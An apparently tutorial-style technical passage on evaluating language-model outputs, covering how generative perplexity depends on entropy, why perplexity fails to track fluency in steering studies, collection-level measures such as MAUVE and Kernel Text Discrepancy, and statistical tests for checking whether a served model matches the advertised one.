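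Small changes in sampling can have a milder version of the same effect. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, point out that at a fixed KL, lowering the entropy by δ multiplies generative perplexity by e^(−δ), so a drop of 0.3 nats per token lowers it by 26%. They could reverse the ranking of three diffusion models by adjusting their temperatures between 0.875 and 1, while the samples still looked reasonably varied. They recommend testing each model at many temperatures and comparing scores at equal entropy. However, their method substitutes word entropy for the true entropy, and the list of 400 tokens shows how far apart the two can be.

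### Why repeated carrots scored best

The same problem affects studies of steering. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) used prompts, fine-tuning and three steering methods to make small Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models write about 60 concepts, such as carrots. It measured the perplexity of the texts with a separate model, OLMo2-13B, and used another language model to rate their fluency from 0 to 2. These ratings agreed reasonably well with human ratings.

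Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was 0. Some of the examples show why:

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", repeated | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots as roots and a source of vitamin A | 5.15 |
| The opening of a story about a rabbit that dreams of the sun | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

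The repetitive text has the lowest perplexity, and a correct but slightly odd question has the highest. Steering often lowered perplexity by making a model repeat the target concept, while fine-tuning often raised it by making the prose more elaborate. A short text can also score worse because it has few predictable tokens to offset the surprising ones.

Perplexity could still be informative despite a correlation of 0, because both very low and very high values can indicate bad text, and a rank correlation can't detect a relationship that changes direction. The program also kept only the most probable tokens that together made up 60% of the probability, which lowers entropy and probably made repetition more common.

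The type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words, did much better, with a correlation of 0.81. It worked because the main fault in these texts was repetition. Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would be sensitive enough for better steering methods. Another weakness is that the first 100 words of a list of common words would get a perfect score.

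Using OLMo as the reference also makes it harder to isolate an intervention's effect. Subtracting q's own negative log-probability would leave the divergence from OLMo, which is above zero even for the unsteered model. If the source model were the reference, an intervention that changed nothing would score zero.

### Comparing collections of texts

Any method that scores texts one at a time and averages the results can miss a model that writes the same good text over and over. Detecting this requires comparing whole collections of texts. MAUVE uses a language model to convert each text into a list of numbers, sorts the texts into clusters, and compares how two collections are spread over the clusters. *Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative, Kernel Text Discrepancy (KTD).

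KTD also represents each text by numbers from inside GPT-2 Large. Some describe how the model's activations vary over the tokens of the text, and others describe its activations at the last token. A function k then rates the similarity of two texts, from nearly 0 for very different ones to 1 for identical ones. With one collection of real texts and one of generated texts,

KTD = mean k(real, real) + mean k(generated, generated) − 2 · mean k(real, generated)

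leaving out comparisons of a text with itself. If both collections come from the same distribution, all three means are about equal and KTD is close to zero. If a generator always writes one text, the second mean is 1, and KTD is large unless real texts are just as uniform.

Jiang and colleagues tested this by damaging collections of 1,024 real web texts in known ways:

| Collection | Generative perplexity | Word entropy within a text | MAUVE | KTD |
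|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real texts | 14.91 | 5.44 | 0.962 | 0.000 |
| One text copied 1,024 times | 6.43 | 5.74 | 0.004 | 1.020 |
| One article with names and numbers changed | 5.54 | 5.24 | 0.004 | 0.939 |
| Each text repeats its first half | 4.62 | 5.26 | 0.052 | 0.246 |
| Easy passages from unrelated texts joined together | 11.42 | 5.58 | 0.826 | 0.043 |
| Repetitive texts mixed with randomly joined ones | 11.37 | 5.44 | 0.639 | 0.029 |

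All five kinds of damage lower generative perplexity. In the last row, word entropy is also almost the same as for real text, because the two halves of the damage shift it in opposite directions. MAUVE and KTD detect all five.

But what these measures detect depends on how they represent a text. In another test, Jiang and colleagues cut 128-token passages into four blocks each and changed the order of the blocks. MAUVE fell only from 0.960 to 0.954, while generative perplexity nearly doubled. Doubling the spaces between words lowered MAUVE to 0.073, though a reader would object far more to the scrambled passages. Franca and Tong found that several collection measures ranked diffusion models almost identically when they used the same representation, while a different representation moved one model from second place to ninth.

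KTD's insensitivity to rare failures is an even bigger weakness. If a share ε of the generated texts is bad and the rest are perfect, KTD is ε² times what it would be if all of them were bad. For example, if 1% of answers collapse into a single text that would give a KTD of 1.02 on its own, the total is 0.0001, too small to notice beside any of the results above. KTD shrinks this fault by a factor of 10,000, whereas a plain average, as in perplexity, would shrink it by a factor of 100. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend counting duplicates, repetitions and invalid outputs separately.

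### Using the source model's text as the reference

MAUVE and KTD usually compare generated text with human text. To check an intervention, a tester can instead compare the answers that p and q write to the same prompts. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) does this to check whether a company selling access to a model is running the one it advertises. The test needs only the text of the answers. It counts the positions at which two answers differ, and checks whether answers from different models differ more than answers from the same model. This simple measure detected common changes, including quantization and fine-tuning.

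To check whether a gap could be due to chance, we can pool both models' answers, split them at random into two groups, and measure the gap again. If many random splits almost never produce a gap as large as the real one, the two models probably write differently. Like KL divergence, this test doesn't measure whether the modified model is worse.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) applied the same kind of test to 8-bit versions of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, and reports that two copies of the same model can differ quite a lot when they run on different systems. A tester should therefore first compare p with a copy of itself running on the hardware and software that will run q.

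Sampling adds noise because the same model can answer a question in many ways. *DiFR* (2025) suggests removing most of this noise by giving both models the same random seed. The seed fixes the random numbers used to choose each token, so an unmodified copy should write nearly the same answer word for word, and a tester can look for places where q's answer differs.
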